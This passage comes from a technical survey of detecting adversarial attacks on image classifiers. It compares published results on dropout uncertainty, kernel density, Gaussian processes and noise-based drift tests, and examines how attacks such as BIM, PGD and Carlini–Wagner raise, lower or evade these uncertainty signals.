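BIM-B has the opposite effect on CIFAR-10. In 96.4% of pairs, the network's uncertainty was no higher for the attacked image than for the noisy one. A detector that flags high uncertainty would therefore reject harmless noisy images before attacked ones, and a system that relied more on low-uncertainty predictions would rely more on its predictions for attacked images.

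The MNIST result shows why the noise control matters. Images attacked with BIM-B had higher uncertainty than their clean versions in 60.7% of pairs, so researchers who didn't test noisy images might conclude that high uncertainty is weak evidence of an attack. But the attacked images had higher uncertainty than images with noise of the same size in only 35.6% of pairs, so in that comparison high uncertainty is weak evidence that an image was not attacked.

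The reversal follows from how dropout uncertainty depends on the lead, which is the logit of the correct class minus that of the wrong class. Suppose there are two classes, and the lead is normally distributed across dropout runs with a standard deviation of 2. The clean image has an average lead of 4.

| Average lead of the correct class | Position of the image | Dropout uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
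| 4 | Clean | 0.016 |
| 0 | On the boundary | 0.099 |
| −4 | As far past the boundary as the clean image was in front of it | 0.016 |
| −8 | Further past the boundary | 0.0001 |

Noise of the same size as the attack barely changes the lead, so the variance across dropout runs stays near 0.016. When the attack brings the image to the decision boundary, different runs predict different classes and the variance is about six times as high. At a lead of −8, nearly every run predicts the wrong class with near-certainty, and the variance is less than a hundredth of its value on the clean image. Entropy rose and then fell in the same way during the attack on the linear model described earlier.

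This calculation assumes that the spread between runs stays constant, but activations may grow as an attack continues, and the spread could grow with them. If the spread grew in proportion to the lead, dropout uncertainty would level off at about 0.02 past the boundary, slightly above the clean value. The very low uncertainty on CIFAR-10 therefore suggests that the lead grew faster than the spread.

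The lengths of the perturbations fit this account. In the simple model, uncertainty returns to its original value when the attack has moved an image twice the distance to the boundary. On MNIST, BIM-B perturbations were 2.05 times as long as BIM-A perturbations (averaging 5.37 and 2.62), and uncertainty rose for roughly half of the attacked images and fell for the rest. On CIFAR-10, BIM-B perturbations were about 4.5 times as long, and uncertainty rose for only 4.0% of images. This is a rough check, since BIM does not move in a straight line and BIM-A images already lie slightly past the boundary.

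Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, independently confirmed the reversal on CIFAR-10. They proposed a different detection score but also retested dropout uncertainty and kernel density, again counting noisy images as unattacked. A detector that used only dropout uncertainty and was trained on FGSM images had a ROC-AUC of 2.65% on BIM-B, so it almost always ranked attacked images as safer than unattacked ones. When they trained the detector on BIM-B images instead, its ROC-AUC on BIM-B was 97.32%.

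The two figures add up to almost exactly 100%, as happens when a detector keeps the same ranking but reverses its direction. After training on BIM-B, the detector flagged *low* uncertainty. Ma and colleagues suggest that BIM-B images lie so far past the boundary that dropping half of their representation no longer changes the prediction much.

A defender could flag both unusually high and unusually low uncertainty. This would probably catch both versions of BIM on CIFAR-10. It would miss attacks that stopped between the two versions, where uncertainty is in the same range as for ordinary images, as it is at a lead of −4 in the example.

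Two attacks with the same perturbation limit can also move uncertainty in opposite directions. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024), in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, attacked single networks with FGSM and PGD, both limited to 8/255 per pixel value, and kept only the successful attacks. Compared with the original images, FGSM raised the entropy of the attacked network's predictions and PGD lowered it. When they averaged the predictions of several versions of the model, only one of which had been targeted, the entropy was slightly higher under PGD than on the originals, probably because the other versions disagreed with the targeted one. Dropout runs share most of their weights, so an attack on the full network is more likely to mislead all of them together. The paper compared attacked images only with clean ones, so its results do not show how noise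 of the same size would affect these measures.

How far an attack goes past the decision boundary also matters for at least one detector that does not use dropout. This detector uses a score proposed by Ma and colleagues, which estimates how quickly the number of neighbouring images grows with distance inside the network. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, tested it against Carlini–Wagner attacks that had to give the wrong class a minimum lead in logits. On CIFAR-10, raising this minimum from 0 to 20 reduced the share of attacks detected from 89% to 43%, even though each detector had trained on attacks with the same minimum as those in its test. Training on a mixture of minimums did not help, as the detection rate was then below 45% at every setting.

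### Adding density to uncertainty

Feinman and colleagues combined the two scores with logistic regression, which learned a weight for each score from labelled attacked, noisy and clean images. The table gives its ROC-AUC for separating attacked images from a combined set of clean and noisy images.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 90.6% | 72.2% | 89.0% |
| BIM-A | 97.2% | 81.1% | 82.1% |
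| BIM-B | 82.1% | 95.4% | 99.9% |
| JSMA | 98.1% | 91.5% | 91.3% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 97.9% | 92.2% | 92.8% |
| All attacks | 92.6% | 85.5% | 90.2% |

The detector needed density as well as uncertainty to achieve these results. The BIM-B version had lower density than the noisy version for 86.7% of MNIST images and 99.1% of CIFAR-10 images, probably because the attack keeps pushing the activations toward the wrong class until they pass the region that class's training images occupy. The prediction then looks very certain even though the activations behind it are unusual.

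The overall figures are evidence that the detector responds to more than the size of a perturbation. The pooled ROC-AUC averages the results against clean and noisy images. Even if the detector separated attacked images from clean ones perfectly, its ROC-AUC against noisy images would have to be at least 85% on MNIST, 71% on CIFAR-10 and 80% on SVHN to produce these averages. For FGSM on CIFAR-10, however, the pooled figure is 72.2%, which could in principle come from a result below chance against noise.

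Pooling all the attacks also makes the noise and the adversarial perturbations less closely matched in size. On CIFAR-10, the pooled test also compares BIM-A images with images carrying the noise matched to FGSM, which is almost six times as large as the BIM-A perturbations, so the results for individual attacks are the fairer test.

Ma and colleagues' retest separates the contributions of the two scores. The figures are ROC-AUCs for detectors trained and tested on the same attack.

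| Dataset and attack | Uncertainty alone | Density alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM | 32.4% | 78.1% | 82.4% |
| MNIST, BIM-A | 91.6% | 98.1% | 99.2% |
| MNIST, BIM-B | 25.5% | 98.6% | 98.8% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 70.5% | 64.9% | 70.4% |
| CIFAR-10, BIM-A | 81.6% | 68.4% | 81.3% |
| CIFAR-10, BIM-B | 97.3% | 98.7% | 98.9% |

On CIFAR-10, adding density to uncertainty did not improve detection of FGSM or BIM-A. Density's main value on this dataset is that it also works on attacks the detector was not trained on. A density detector trained only on FGSM had a ROC-AUC of 89.7% on BIM-B, compared with 2.65% for the equivalent uncertainty detector.

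The MNIST ROC-AUCs of 32.4% and 25.5% for uncertainty alone are harder to explain, because a detector trained on an attack should at least learn whether that attack raises or lowers the score. A few attacked images with extremely high variance may have pulled the fitted weight in the wrong direction. The FGSM result also conflicts with that of Feinman and colleagues, who found higher uncertainty under attack in 79.5% of pairs. Their finding may therefore not hold for other small MNIST networks.

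### Why Rawat and colleagues found a similar rise

Rawat and colleagues reported that uncertainty behaved very similarly under attack and under noise, while Feinman and colleagues reported a much larger change under attack than under noise. The two experiments differ in at least five ways.

| | Rawat and colleagues | Feinman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | FGSM | FGSM, BIM-A, BIM-B, JSMA, Carlini–Wagner |
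| Average perturbation length on MNIST | About 14 before clipping, in the plots | 2.6 to 6.2 |
| Model | Four kinds of Bayesian network, one of them using dropout | Dropout networks |
| Measure | Predictive entropy, mutual information, variation ratio | Variance of the predictions |
| Comparison | Curves and plots of whole sets | Each attacked image with its own noisy version |

The choice of attack probably explains much of the disagreement. The clearest separation came from attacks that Rawat and colleagues did not run, especially BIM-A. FGSM was the only attack both groups used on MNIST, and its separation was less clear, with 79.5% of attacked images having higher uncertainty than their noisy versions.

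The type of comparison matters almost as much. A difference that appears in 79.5% of pairs can easily disappear in a plot of a whole test set, where clear and sloppy digits differ by more than the effect of the attack. Rawat and colleagues could have found similar-looking sets of points even if the network was more uncertain about most attacked digits than about their noisy versions.

Perturbation size probably partly explains why noisy and attacked images looked similar. Noise matched to BIM-A on MNIST has σ = 0.128, which leaves digits easy to classify, so images at the decision boundary stand out as uncertain. At σ = 0.5, noise makes many predictions uncertain, so any difference between noisy and attacked images is harder to see.

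Differences in the model and the measure are less convincing explanations, at least for dropout. Rawat and colleagues' dropout network was also a small convolutional network with a dropout rate of 0.5, and prediction variance closely follows mutual information, one of their three measures. The other three Bayesian networks may well behave differently. Settling this would require running BIM-A, BIM-B and FGSM on the same Bayesian networks, with matched noise, and reporting both paired shares and ROC-AUCs for every measure.

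For a defender, the two results are compatible. Uncertainty can rise under both attack and noise and still rise more under most attacks.

### Carlini and Wagner's re-evaluation

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-examined ten detection methods from seven papers, including dropout uncertainty and kernel density, which they tested separately. They used their own attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation in L2 norm that makes the network predict a chosen wrong class.

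They first ran the attack without taking the detector into account. Dropout uncertainty, measured over 30 runs per image, detected 75% of attacked images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. These results support Feinman and colleagues' conclusion for attacks that stop near the boundary, and the CIFAR-10 result comes from a different, more accurate network (91.5%). But the test favours the detector, because an attack that minimizes the size of the perturbation will usually stop where dropout uncertainty is highest.

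Carlini and Wagner give no false positive rate with these two figures, but they report that on MNIST the detector caught 96% of FGSM and JSMA attacks and flagged fewer than 1% of clean images. They report no results on noisy images, so their evaluation does not show how often the detector would flag noise as an attack.

When the attacker knew about the dropout detector and adapted to it, 98% of attacks succeeded, but they needed larger perturbations. Carlini and Wagner still judged it the only one of the ten detectors they had not completely broken, and considered randomisation the most promising direction for future work. That judgement is relative to the other nine detectors. Forcing an attacker to make larger changes is useful, but on CIFAR-10 the changes were still too small for people to see.

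Kernel density did worse. It detected the attack on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10, 80% of attacked images had a higher density than the originals, so a rule that flags low density would be more likely to flag the originals. On MNIST, an attacker who knew about the defence could evade the density detector, though with perturbations large enough for people to begin to notice.

The CIFAR-10 result conflicts with the other two studies. Feinman and colleagues found lower density in 92.4% of images under their version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which restricts the number of changed pixels. Ma and colleagues used Carlini and Wagner's attack code and still measured a ROC-AUC of 91.4% for density alone. Ma and colleagues' network was a 12-layer convolutional network like the one Feinman and colleagues used, while Carlini and Wagner used a ResNet, a deeper design with shortcuts between layers. Density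 depends on how a network arranges images in its last hidden layer, so the choice of network is a plausible cause of the conflict. Density also depends on the bandwidth, which Feinman and colleagues' code sets to 1.20 for MNIST, while Ma and colleagues found 3.79 best for their network.

Carlini and Wagner warn that results on MNIST may not carry over to CIFAR-10. One of the other detectors seemed to work on MNIST only because attacks slightly brightened the black border pixels. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, they detected no difference. This supports the suspicion that brightened border pixels contributed to the rise in uncertainty in some of Rawat and colleagues' networks.

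Later researchers kept testing the detector that combines density and dropout uncertainty. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review that retested eight detectors, also treated noisy images as clean when it trained this one. *MEAD* (2022) tested it on CIFAR-10 against attacks with four objectives, such as lowering the probability of the correct class or changing the predicted probabilities as much as possible. In one setting, PGD could change an image's pixel values by a total of at most 5. The detector's ROC-AUC was then between 56.5% and 67.9%, depending on the attack's objective. To catch 95% of attacks, it had to flag at least 93% of unattacked images.

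*MEAD* also reports a ROC-AUC of 41.3% for the worst case across the four objectives and describes the detector as worse than random in most settings. The figure is low partly because the scoring rule counts only the most successful of an attacker's several attempts, so even a detector that guesses will score below 50%. The results for single objectives do not have this problem and are still far below the 85.5% that Feinman and colleagues reported for CIFAR-10.

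## Attacks that leave uncertainty low or change it on purpose

Dropout uncertainty was usually high for attacks that stopped near the decision boundary and low for an attack that went well past it. Whether a better measure could detect both kinds of attack depends on the source of the uncertainty. Mutual information measures the part that researchers call epistemic uncertainty.

Epistemic uncertainty should reveal an attack if the attacked image lies where the training data only weakly constrain the predictions. It will fail if the data do constrain the predictions there, or if the approximation to the Bayesian network leaves out the versions of the network that would have disagreed. An attacker can also search for a perturbation on which all the versions agree.

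### Ambiguous digits and unfamiliar ones

Smith and Gal tested the distinction on MNIST by blending pairs of digits in two ways. The first method averaged the pixels, which superimposes one digit on the other and gives an image unlike anything in the training set. The second blended compressed versions of the digits from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs it. This gives a plausible but ambiguous digit, such as one halfway between a 1 and a 7.

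Predictive entropy was high for both kinds of blend. Mutual information stayed roughly constant along the plausible blends and peaked in the middle of the pixel blends. The same difference appeared across 3,000 halfway blends of digits from different classes. Mutual information, unlike entropy, therefore separates unfamiliar images from ambiguous ones, at least for this network.

A detector based on mutual information would flag the superimposed digits even though nobody had attacked them. It should also flag Gaussian noise strong enough to make an image look unfamiliar.

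### Where dropout is wrongly certain

Smith and Gal mapped where a dropout network was uncertain. They compressed MNIST into two dimensions, turned each point in that space back into an image, and measured the network's uncertainty on it. Near the training data, the results were as expected, with high entropy and low mutual information between neighbouring classes.

Further from the data, there were holes where the network made very confident predictions about meaningless images, such as classifying one shape as a 2. In other large regions far from any training data, entropy was high but mutual information was low, so a detector that used only mutual information would miss unfamiliar images that entropy would flag.

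Smith and Gal attribute the holes to the dropout approximation. The posterior over a network's weights can have several separate peaks, each corresponding to a different way of fitting the training data, but dropout varies the weights around only one of them. The networks it samples may therefore all extrapolate in the same way, and an attacker can exploit the regions where they wrongly agree.

Their remedy was to train several dropout networks from different starting weights and pool all their predictions. Suppose every run of one network gives a meaningless image a 99% probability of being a 2. The mutual information is zero because the runs agree. If every run of a second network gives 99% to a 7 instead, the pooled average is split almost evenly between 2 and 7, and the mutual information rises to 0.92 bits.

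Even a small ensemble removed some of the holes. Smith and Gal show this only in a picture of the map, give no detection rate for it, and did not attack the ensemble. They also note that networks trained this way are not guaranteed to represent the true posterior.

### Cats and dogs

The larger test used photographs of cats and dogs. Smith and Gal took a ResNet pretrained on ImageNet, replaced its last layer with dropout and a new output layer, and averaged 20 runs per image. The unattacked group contained clean photographs and photographs with Gaussian noise. The table gives the ROC-AUC for each measure at the smaller of two attack sizes, an L∞ limit of 5, presumably in brightness levels. The momentum attack is a version of BIM that keeps part of its direction from earlier steps.

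| Attack | Predictions changed | Entropy, dropout off | Entropy, dropout on | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 90.0% | 32.2% | 7.1% | 72.8% |
| FGSM | 56.3% | 43.9% | 42.6% | 55.7% |
| Momentum | 91.7% | 34.7% | 4.8% | 65.7% |

The share of predictions changed refers to the network with dropout on. Only mutual information was above chance, and it fell to 49.7% for FGSM images that changed the prediction. A detector that flagged low entropy would have had a ROC-AUC of about 93% on BIM, far better than mutual information, which Smith and Gal conclude is the useful measure. Like the reversed dropout detector of Feinman and colleagues, this detector would depend on the attacker continuing well past the decision boundary. In Smith and Gal's results, every attack changed more predictions with dropout on than with it off, although they say that dropout makes networks harder to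 attack.

Feng and colleagues later found three errors in the code. It leaked statistics of the test batch into the predictions, cropped the noisy images incorrectly, and applied the softmax function twice. As a result, the network accepted noisy images and rejected both clean and attacked ones. If there were as many clean images as noisy ones, this could account for the whole result, because a ROC-AUC of 100% against noisy images and 45.6% against clean ones averages to 72.8%. After Feng and colleagues corrected the errors, detection was no better than chance, and mutual information had no advantage over entropy.

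This removes the main evidence that epistemic uncertainty reveals attacks on realistic photographs. The MNIST maps are unaffected by the faulty attack evaluation, but they don't measure detection.

Smith and Gal expected better approximations of the posterior to make networks harder to fool. Feng and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the slow but accurate sampling method, on a network of about 100,000 weights. They used the same rejection score as in their other tests, where random rejection gives 50%. On MNIST under PGD, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored 63.2%, compared with 24.6% for dropout. It scored 60.2% when the attacker also tried to keep uncertainty low. Against the same two attacks on Fashion-MNIST, it scored 47.7% and 41.3%, both worse than random rejection. The better approximation helped considerably but did not make the detector reliable, and these tests don't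 show whether the benefit would persist in larger networks.

Standard attacks can lower uncertainty in large pretrained models too. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) tested CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to text descriptions, on 16 datasets. Three strong attacks that changed each pixel value by at most one brightness level reduced accuracy and predictive entropy on most of the datasets. The paper proposes a form of adversarial training that also regularises the model's uncertainty, and reports that it gives a more consistent ordering between clean and attacked images.

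### Uncertainty that grows with distance

Gaussian processes avoid one weakness of dropout, because their uncertainty is tied directly to distance from the training data. A Gaussian process predicts from the similarity between a new input and each training example. The usual similarity measure, the RBF kernel, falls with the squared L2 distance. In the simplest case, with one noise-free training example and a starting variance of 1, the variance at distance d is

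$$1 - e^{-d^2/\ell^2}$$

where ℓ is a length scale. The variance is 0.01 at a tenth of the length scale, 0.63 at one length scale and 0.98 at two.

Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017), in *How Wrong Am I?*, used this uncertainty in a simple detector. For both the variance and the score behind the prediction, they recorded the range that covered 95% of benign test inputs, and they flagged any input outside either range. The tasks were detecting spam, detecting malicious PDF files, and telling apart the digits in each of two MNIST pairs. The table shows the results for attacks computed on an ordinary neural network and applied to the Gaussian process. Each cell gives the classifier's accuracy on the attacked inputs, then the share that the detector flagged.

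| Task | Benign inputs flagged | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | FGSM, ε = 0.4 | Carlini–Wagner (L2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 8.1% | 7.0%, 5.9% | 5.6%, 100% | 71.6%, 0% |
| MNIST, 1 or 9 | 8.9% | 99.1%, 3.7% | 40.7%, 100% | 99.8%, 0.2% |
| MNIST, 3 or 8 | 0.4% | 93.1%, 0% | 49.1%, 0% | 54.4%, 0% |
| Malicious PDFs | 11.0% | 98.5%, 0% | 95.0%, 0% | – |

The detector caught every attack that used a large FGSM step on spam and on the first pair of digits. For spam, though, an attacker had no reason to take such a large step. At ε = 0.1, the classifier was already wrong on 93% of the attacked emails, and the detector flagged a smaller share of them than of ordinary emails. Quadrupling the step barely reduced accuracy further, and the detector then caught every attack.

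The attacks on the 3s and 8s worked, and the detector missed them. It also missed the attacks on the PDF files, but this matters less because most of them failed to change the prediction. The Carlini–Wagner attack went undetected almost everywhere. Grosse and colleagues suggest that this is because the attack minimises the L2 length of the perturbation, the same distance the RBF kernel uses.

As with Rawat and colleagues' networks, random noise as long as the FGSM step might have raised the uncertainty just as much.

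### Gaussian processes on top of neural networks

Plain Gaussian processes work badly on complex images, partly because the distance between two images' pixels is a poor measure of how similar their content is. In *Adversarial Examples, Uncertainty, and Transfer Testing Robustness*, Bradshaw, Matthews and Ghahramani (2017) used a convolutional network to convert the image into features and a Gaussian process to classify those features, and they trained both parts together.

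On MNIST, the hybrid made fewer errors under FGSM than an ordinary network of the same base design, even when the adversarial images were generated using the ordinary network. For large perturbations, the hybrid's entropy rose towards the maximum, meaning it gave all ten classes similar probabilities. The Carlini–Wagner attack failed against the hybrid on 381 of 1,000 images. Where it succeeded, the perturbations were on average 0.529 longer than those needed against the ordinary network.

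A defender would want the rise in entropy. The hybrid's resistance to attack is less certain, because FGSM did more damage to it when Bradshaw and colleagues computed the attack on the ordinary network than when they computed it on the hybrid itself. An attacker with full knowledge of a model should do at least as well as one without it, so the hybrid's gradients were probably a poor guide to its errors. This may explain some of the 381 failures.

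The hybrid also measures distance between features instead of pixels. An attacker could therefore get a wrong prediction with low uncertainty by moving an image's features close to those of training images from the wrong class. The large FGSM steps in this study did not test that.

### Wrong, confident and apparently familiar

Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, searched for the smallest perturbation that made a Gaussian process choose the wrong class with confidence above 0.95, while leaving its uncertainty no higher than on the original input. They trained each classifier on only 750 examples, using spam detection and two-class problems from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

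The attack changed the prediction every time, although the confidence often ended just below the target, at about 0.948. Keeping uncertainty low barely increased the size of the perturbation. On the 3s and 8s, the average change per pixel was 0.030 with this requirement and 0.029 without it, and on the 1s and 9s it was 0.053 either way. Most of the altered images still looked like the originals.

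Grosse and colleagues then gave the same images to Bayesian neural networks that they had not used in the attack. These networks misclassified many of the images, often with high confidence and low uncertainty. On ordinary Carlini–Wagner images, computed for a non-Bayesian network, wrong predictions tended to be less confident, as usual. The evidence for this transfer is a set of histograms, which show a tendency but don't establish a particular rate of evasion. The transfer is still a serious problem for a defender who relies on keeping the exact model secret, because the images were made using a different kind of Bayesian model.

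### Raising uncertainty on digits and lowering it on letters

An attacker may care about uncertainty even when the predicted class doesn't change. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua trained a small Bayesian neural network, with two hidden layers of ten units, on the MNIST digits. They also tested it on notMNIST, which contains images of the letters A to J. A digit classifier should be uncertain about letters, and before the attack the network's entropy was higher on letters than on digits.

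The attacks were meant to reverse this by raising entropy on digits and lowering it on letters. With an L2 limit of 0.5, they nearly eliminated the difference between the two groups. On a scale where black and white differ by 1, Gaussian noise with the same L2 norm would have a standard deviation of about 0.018, or less than five brightness levels.

Raising entropy was easier than lowering it. One likely reason is that a digit only has to approach a decision boundary to become uncertain, while an unfamiliar letter has to reach a region where all the versions of the model agree. The researchers then mixed equal numbers of digits and letters and kept only the images with the lowest entropy. Without an attack, most of the images they kept were digits, and accuracy was high. Under attack, accuracy fell sharply whatever share of the images they kept.

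A simpler experiment in the same paper shows what an attacker can and cannot change. In Bayesian linear regression with known noise in the data, the variance of a prediction is

$$x^\top \Lambda^{-1} x + \sigma_y^2$$

The first term is the epistemic part, because the matrix Λ grows as data accumulate. The second term is the noise in the outcome, which no change to x can affect. With 1,000 training points and two independent inputs, the attacker could not raise the variance much. When the two inputs had a correlation of about 0.98, an attack of the same size succeeded, because the data showed little about what happens when the inputs move in opposite directions. More data therefore protects uncertainty estimates only in the directions that the data cover. Images have many directions in which training examples hardly vary.

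### Changing the ranking without changing the answers

A system can also fail because it trusts the wrong predictions. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, studied attacks that lower a network's confidence when it is right and raise it when it is wrong. These attacks do not change any predicted class, so monitoring accuracy would not reveal them.

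They measured the damage by ranking images by confidence, keeping the most confident share, and finding the error rate among those kept. The table shows the average of this error rate over all possible shares of 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The column for random ranking equals the network's overall error rate. The attacker had no access to the target network's weights and worked from ten other networks, all ResNet50s.

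| Network and score | Random ranking | No attack | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.005 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, softmax | 24.0% | 7.0% | 14.2% | 43.7% | 45.7% |
| Five ResNet50s, averaged | 22.4% | 6.4% | 8.3% | 27.9% | 38.1% |
| MobileNetV2, softmax | 28.2% | 9.0% | 10.4% | 23.7% | 31.8% |
| MobileNetV2, dropout entropy | 28.2% | 9.5% | 10.4% | 21.3% | 27.5% |

At ε = 0.005, or about 1.3 brightness levels, choosing images by ResNet50's confidence gave more errors than choosing them at random. The ensemble did better than ResNet50 but also ended up worse than random choice. Dropout protected MobileNetV2 slightly. The smallest attack changed pixel values by about an eighth of a brightness level, so saving the image in an ordinary 8-bit format would erase it, but would not erase the larger attacks.

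When the attacker had full access to EfficientNet, another ImageNet classifier, almost all of its 20% most confident predictions were wrong at ε = 0.005. Galil and El-Yaniv also attacked SelectiveNet, a network trained to decline uncertain inputs. At the same ε, its error rate on the CIFAR-10 images it accepted rose from 0.67% to as much as 8.29%. However, the attacker needs the correct label, or another model accurate enough to supply it, to know whether to raise or lower confidence.

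Later work relaxed this requirement and studied other aims. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) studies attacks that make the uncertainty estimate misleading, whether or not the prediction is right, and focuses on those that lower it. *Calibration Attacks* (2024) keeps the predicted class fixed and studies four aims: making the model overconfident, making it underconfident, maximizing the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, and randomizing confidence. Its attacks made the model's confidence badly wrong without changing its accuracy.

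Defences are at an early stage. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) describes two defences from *Calibration Attacks*. One trains on images attacked to maximise the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, and the other moves low confidence scores into a higher range. Ordinary adversarial training is a doubtful substitute, since Galil and El-Yaniv found that it gave no significant protection against their attack. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) also reports that perturbations targeting entropy exposed poor calibration in an adversarially trained model that had seemed robust under standard attacks.

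### Noise has no aim

Random noise can raise or lower uncertainty on a particular image, but only by chance. If the decision boundary is flat, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.005 on a 224 by 224 colour photograph would typically shift the gap between two class scores about 1/310 as much as an attack that moved every pixel value by 0.005 in the most effective direction. This is why such small attacks can reorder a network's confidence when noise of the same size should hardly affect it.

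Most of these studies did not check this with noisy images. Neither study by Grosse and colleagues includes noise, and Bradshaw and colleagues, Galil and El-Yaniv, and *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* compare attacked images with clean ones. Smith and Gal included noisy photographs, and Feng and colleagues say the noise had the same perturbation level as the attacks, but the cropping error spoiled the comparison.

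The best control comes from Feng and colleagues' experiments on unfamiliar images. They mixed equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images and attacked the unfamiliar ones to make the networks less uncertain about them. They also ran the test with noise, presumably with σ equal to the attack's ε, as in their other benchmark. Scores are on the same scale as before.

| Familiar and unfamiliar images | Method | No change | Noise | FGSM | PGD |
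|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 83.9% | 83.7% | 61.0% | 47.2% |
| MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | MC dropout | 83.9% | 83.8% | 55.2% | 20.0% |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | MC dropout | 77.5% | 78.2% | 75.3% | 15.3% |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | Bayes by Backprop | 79.2% | 78.3% | 73.0% | 15.3% |

Noise changed the scores by less than one percentage point. PGD made the networks reject familiar images before unfamiliar ones, and on CIFAR-10 it brought the scores close to the minimum of 12.5%. Because σ was equal to ε, the noise before clipping was about as long as the PGD perturbation or longer, so PGD's larger effect came from the direction of its perturbation.

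A defender can't treat low uncertainty alone as a sign of attack, because clean images also have low uncertainty. In this test, the attack moved the house-number images into the range of uncertainty where the network's most reliable predictions usually lie, and any threshold that rejected them would also have rejected many clean CIFAR-10 photographs.

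## Adding noise to an input to test whether it was attacked

A defender can also change an incoming image, usually by adding noise, and watch how the network responds. Unlike dropout, these tests leave the network unchanged. They assume that an attack succeeds only by finding an unusual direction in which to change the image, so the wrong answer may be fragile and noise may partly undo it.

The earlier flat-boundary example gives some reason to doubt tests that check whether noise changes the prediction, because after a long enough attack the prediction was as stable under fresh noise as it was for the clean image. *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) proposed a test that measures the direction in which noise shifts the class scores, which doesn't require the prediction to change.

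### The drift of the logit differences

The network computes the logit of each class c from φ(x), the activations of its last hidden layer, as $z_c(x) = w_c\cdot\phi(x)$, where $w_c$ holds the weights for that class. Suppose the network predicts class a for an incoming image. For every other class b, the test takes the difference

$$D_{ab}(x) = z_b(x) - z_a(x)$$

which is negative because a has the highest logit. It then adds noise η and records the change:

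$$g_{ab}(x,\eta) = D_{ab}(x+\eta) - D_{ab}(x) = (w_b - w_a)\cdot\big(\phi(x+\eta)-\phi(x)\big)$$

A positive value means that the noise has moved the image towards class b at the expense of class a.

Some drift is normal, and it differs between pairs of classes. Roth and colleagues therefore standardise it. Over training images of class a and many noise draws, they compute the mean $\mu_{ab}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{ab}$ of the change. The score for a new image is

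$$s_{ab}(x) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_\eta\big[g_{ab}(x,\eta)\big] - \mu_{ab}}{\sigma_{ab}}$$

and the test flags the image if $s_{ab}(x)$ reaches a threshold $\tau_{ab}$ for at least one class b. Each pair of classes has its own threshold. Roth and colleagues chose the thresholds on held-out clean and attacked images, to catch as many attacks as possible while flagging fewer than 1% of clean images.

In an example with invented numbers, a network classifies an image as a dog, with logits of 9 for dog, 6 for cat and −1 for ship. Across noisy copies of the image, the logits average 7.5, 6.3 and 0.

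| | Cat | Ship |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from dog, image as received | −3 | −10 |
| Average difference with noise | −1.2 | −7.5 |
| Change | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Mean change for clean dogs | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| Standard deviation for clean dogs | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Standardised score | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Threshold | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The test flags the image because of its cat score. Without standardisation, ship would have looked more suspicious than cat, although clean dog images shift towards ship nearly as much. The average logits still favour dog, so a detector that relied on a change in the prediction would probably have missed the attack.

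The same scores can also be used to correct the prediction. The best guess at the original label is the class whose score exceeds its threshold by the most, here cat. Roth and colleagues got better results by training a small logistic regression on all the scores.

They used several kinds of noise (Gaussian, uniform and Bernoulli) at several strengths, with 256 draws per combination, and took a majority vote. Ten combinations would require 2,560 runs of the network per image. They report that using only the best combination, with fewer draws, was about ten times faster and not much worse.

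### Why attacked images drift

Roth and colleagues made several measurements to explain the drift, mostly on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network. When they shifted clean images by about the same expected distance in adversarial and random directions, the activations φ(x) moved significantly further under the adversarial shifts.

Adversarial perturbations also moved the activations in a more specific direction than random noise did. To make a network classify a dog as a cat, an attacker needs the activations to shift along $w_{cat} - w_{dog}$, since no other component of the shift affects the difference between the two logits. The measured shift under attack aligned strongly with this vector. Roth and colleagues gave random noise an advantage by taking its best alignment with any pair of classes, but that alignment was still much smaller.

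These two results are about the attack itself, which the defender does not observe. The test relies on another measurement, for which Roth and colleagues added noise to images that had already been attacked. The resulting shift aligned with the weight difference between the true and wrong classes more strongly than any clean image's shift aligned with the weight difference for its best-matching pair of classes.

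Attacked images lie farther from the decision boundary than clean ones on average, so closeness to the boundary does not explain their response to noise. Roth and colleagues measured the distance with DeepFool, an attack that looks for the shortest path to a decision boundary. The average L2 distance was 0.37 for attacked images and 0.27 for clean ones. Another of their measurements agrees with this. On the straight line from a clean image to its attacked version, the two logits crossed 43% of the way along, so the attacked image was about 1.3 times as far from the crossing as the clean image was.

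If the boundary were flat, these distances would make attacked images *more* stable than clean ones. Noise with σ = 0.1 would push a clean image across the boundary about 0.35% of the time and an attacked image about 0.01% of the time. The drift must therefore come from something the flat-boundary model leaves out.

What it leaves out is curvature. Gaussian noise has a mean of zero, so if the logits were linear in the pixel values, noise would not change the average logit difference at all, for clean or attacked images. With small noise and d input values, the average change is approximately

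$$\mathbb{E}_\eta\big[g_{ab}(x,\eta)\big] \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{\partial^2 D_{ab}}{\partial x_i^2}$$

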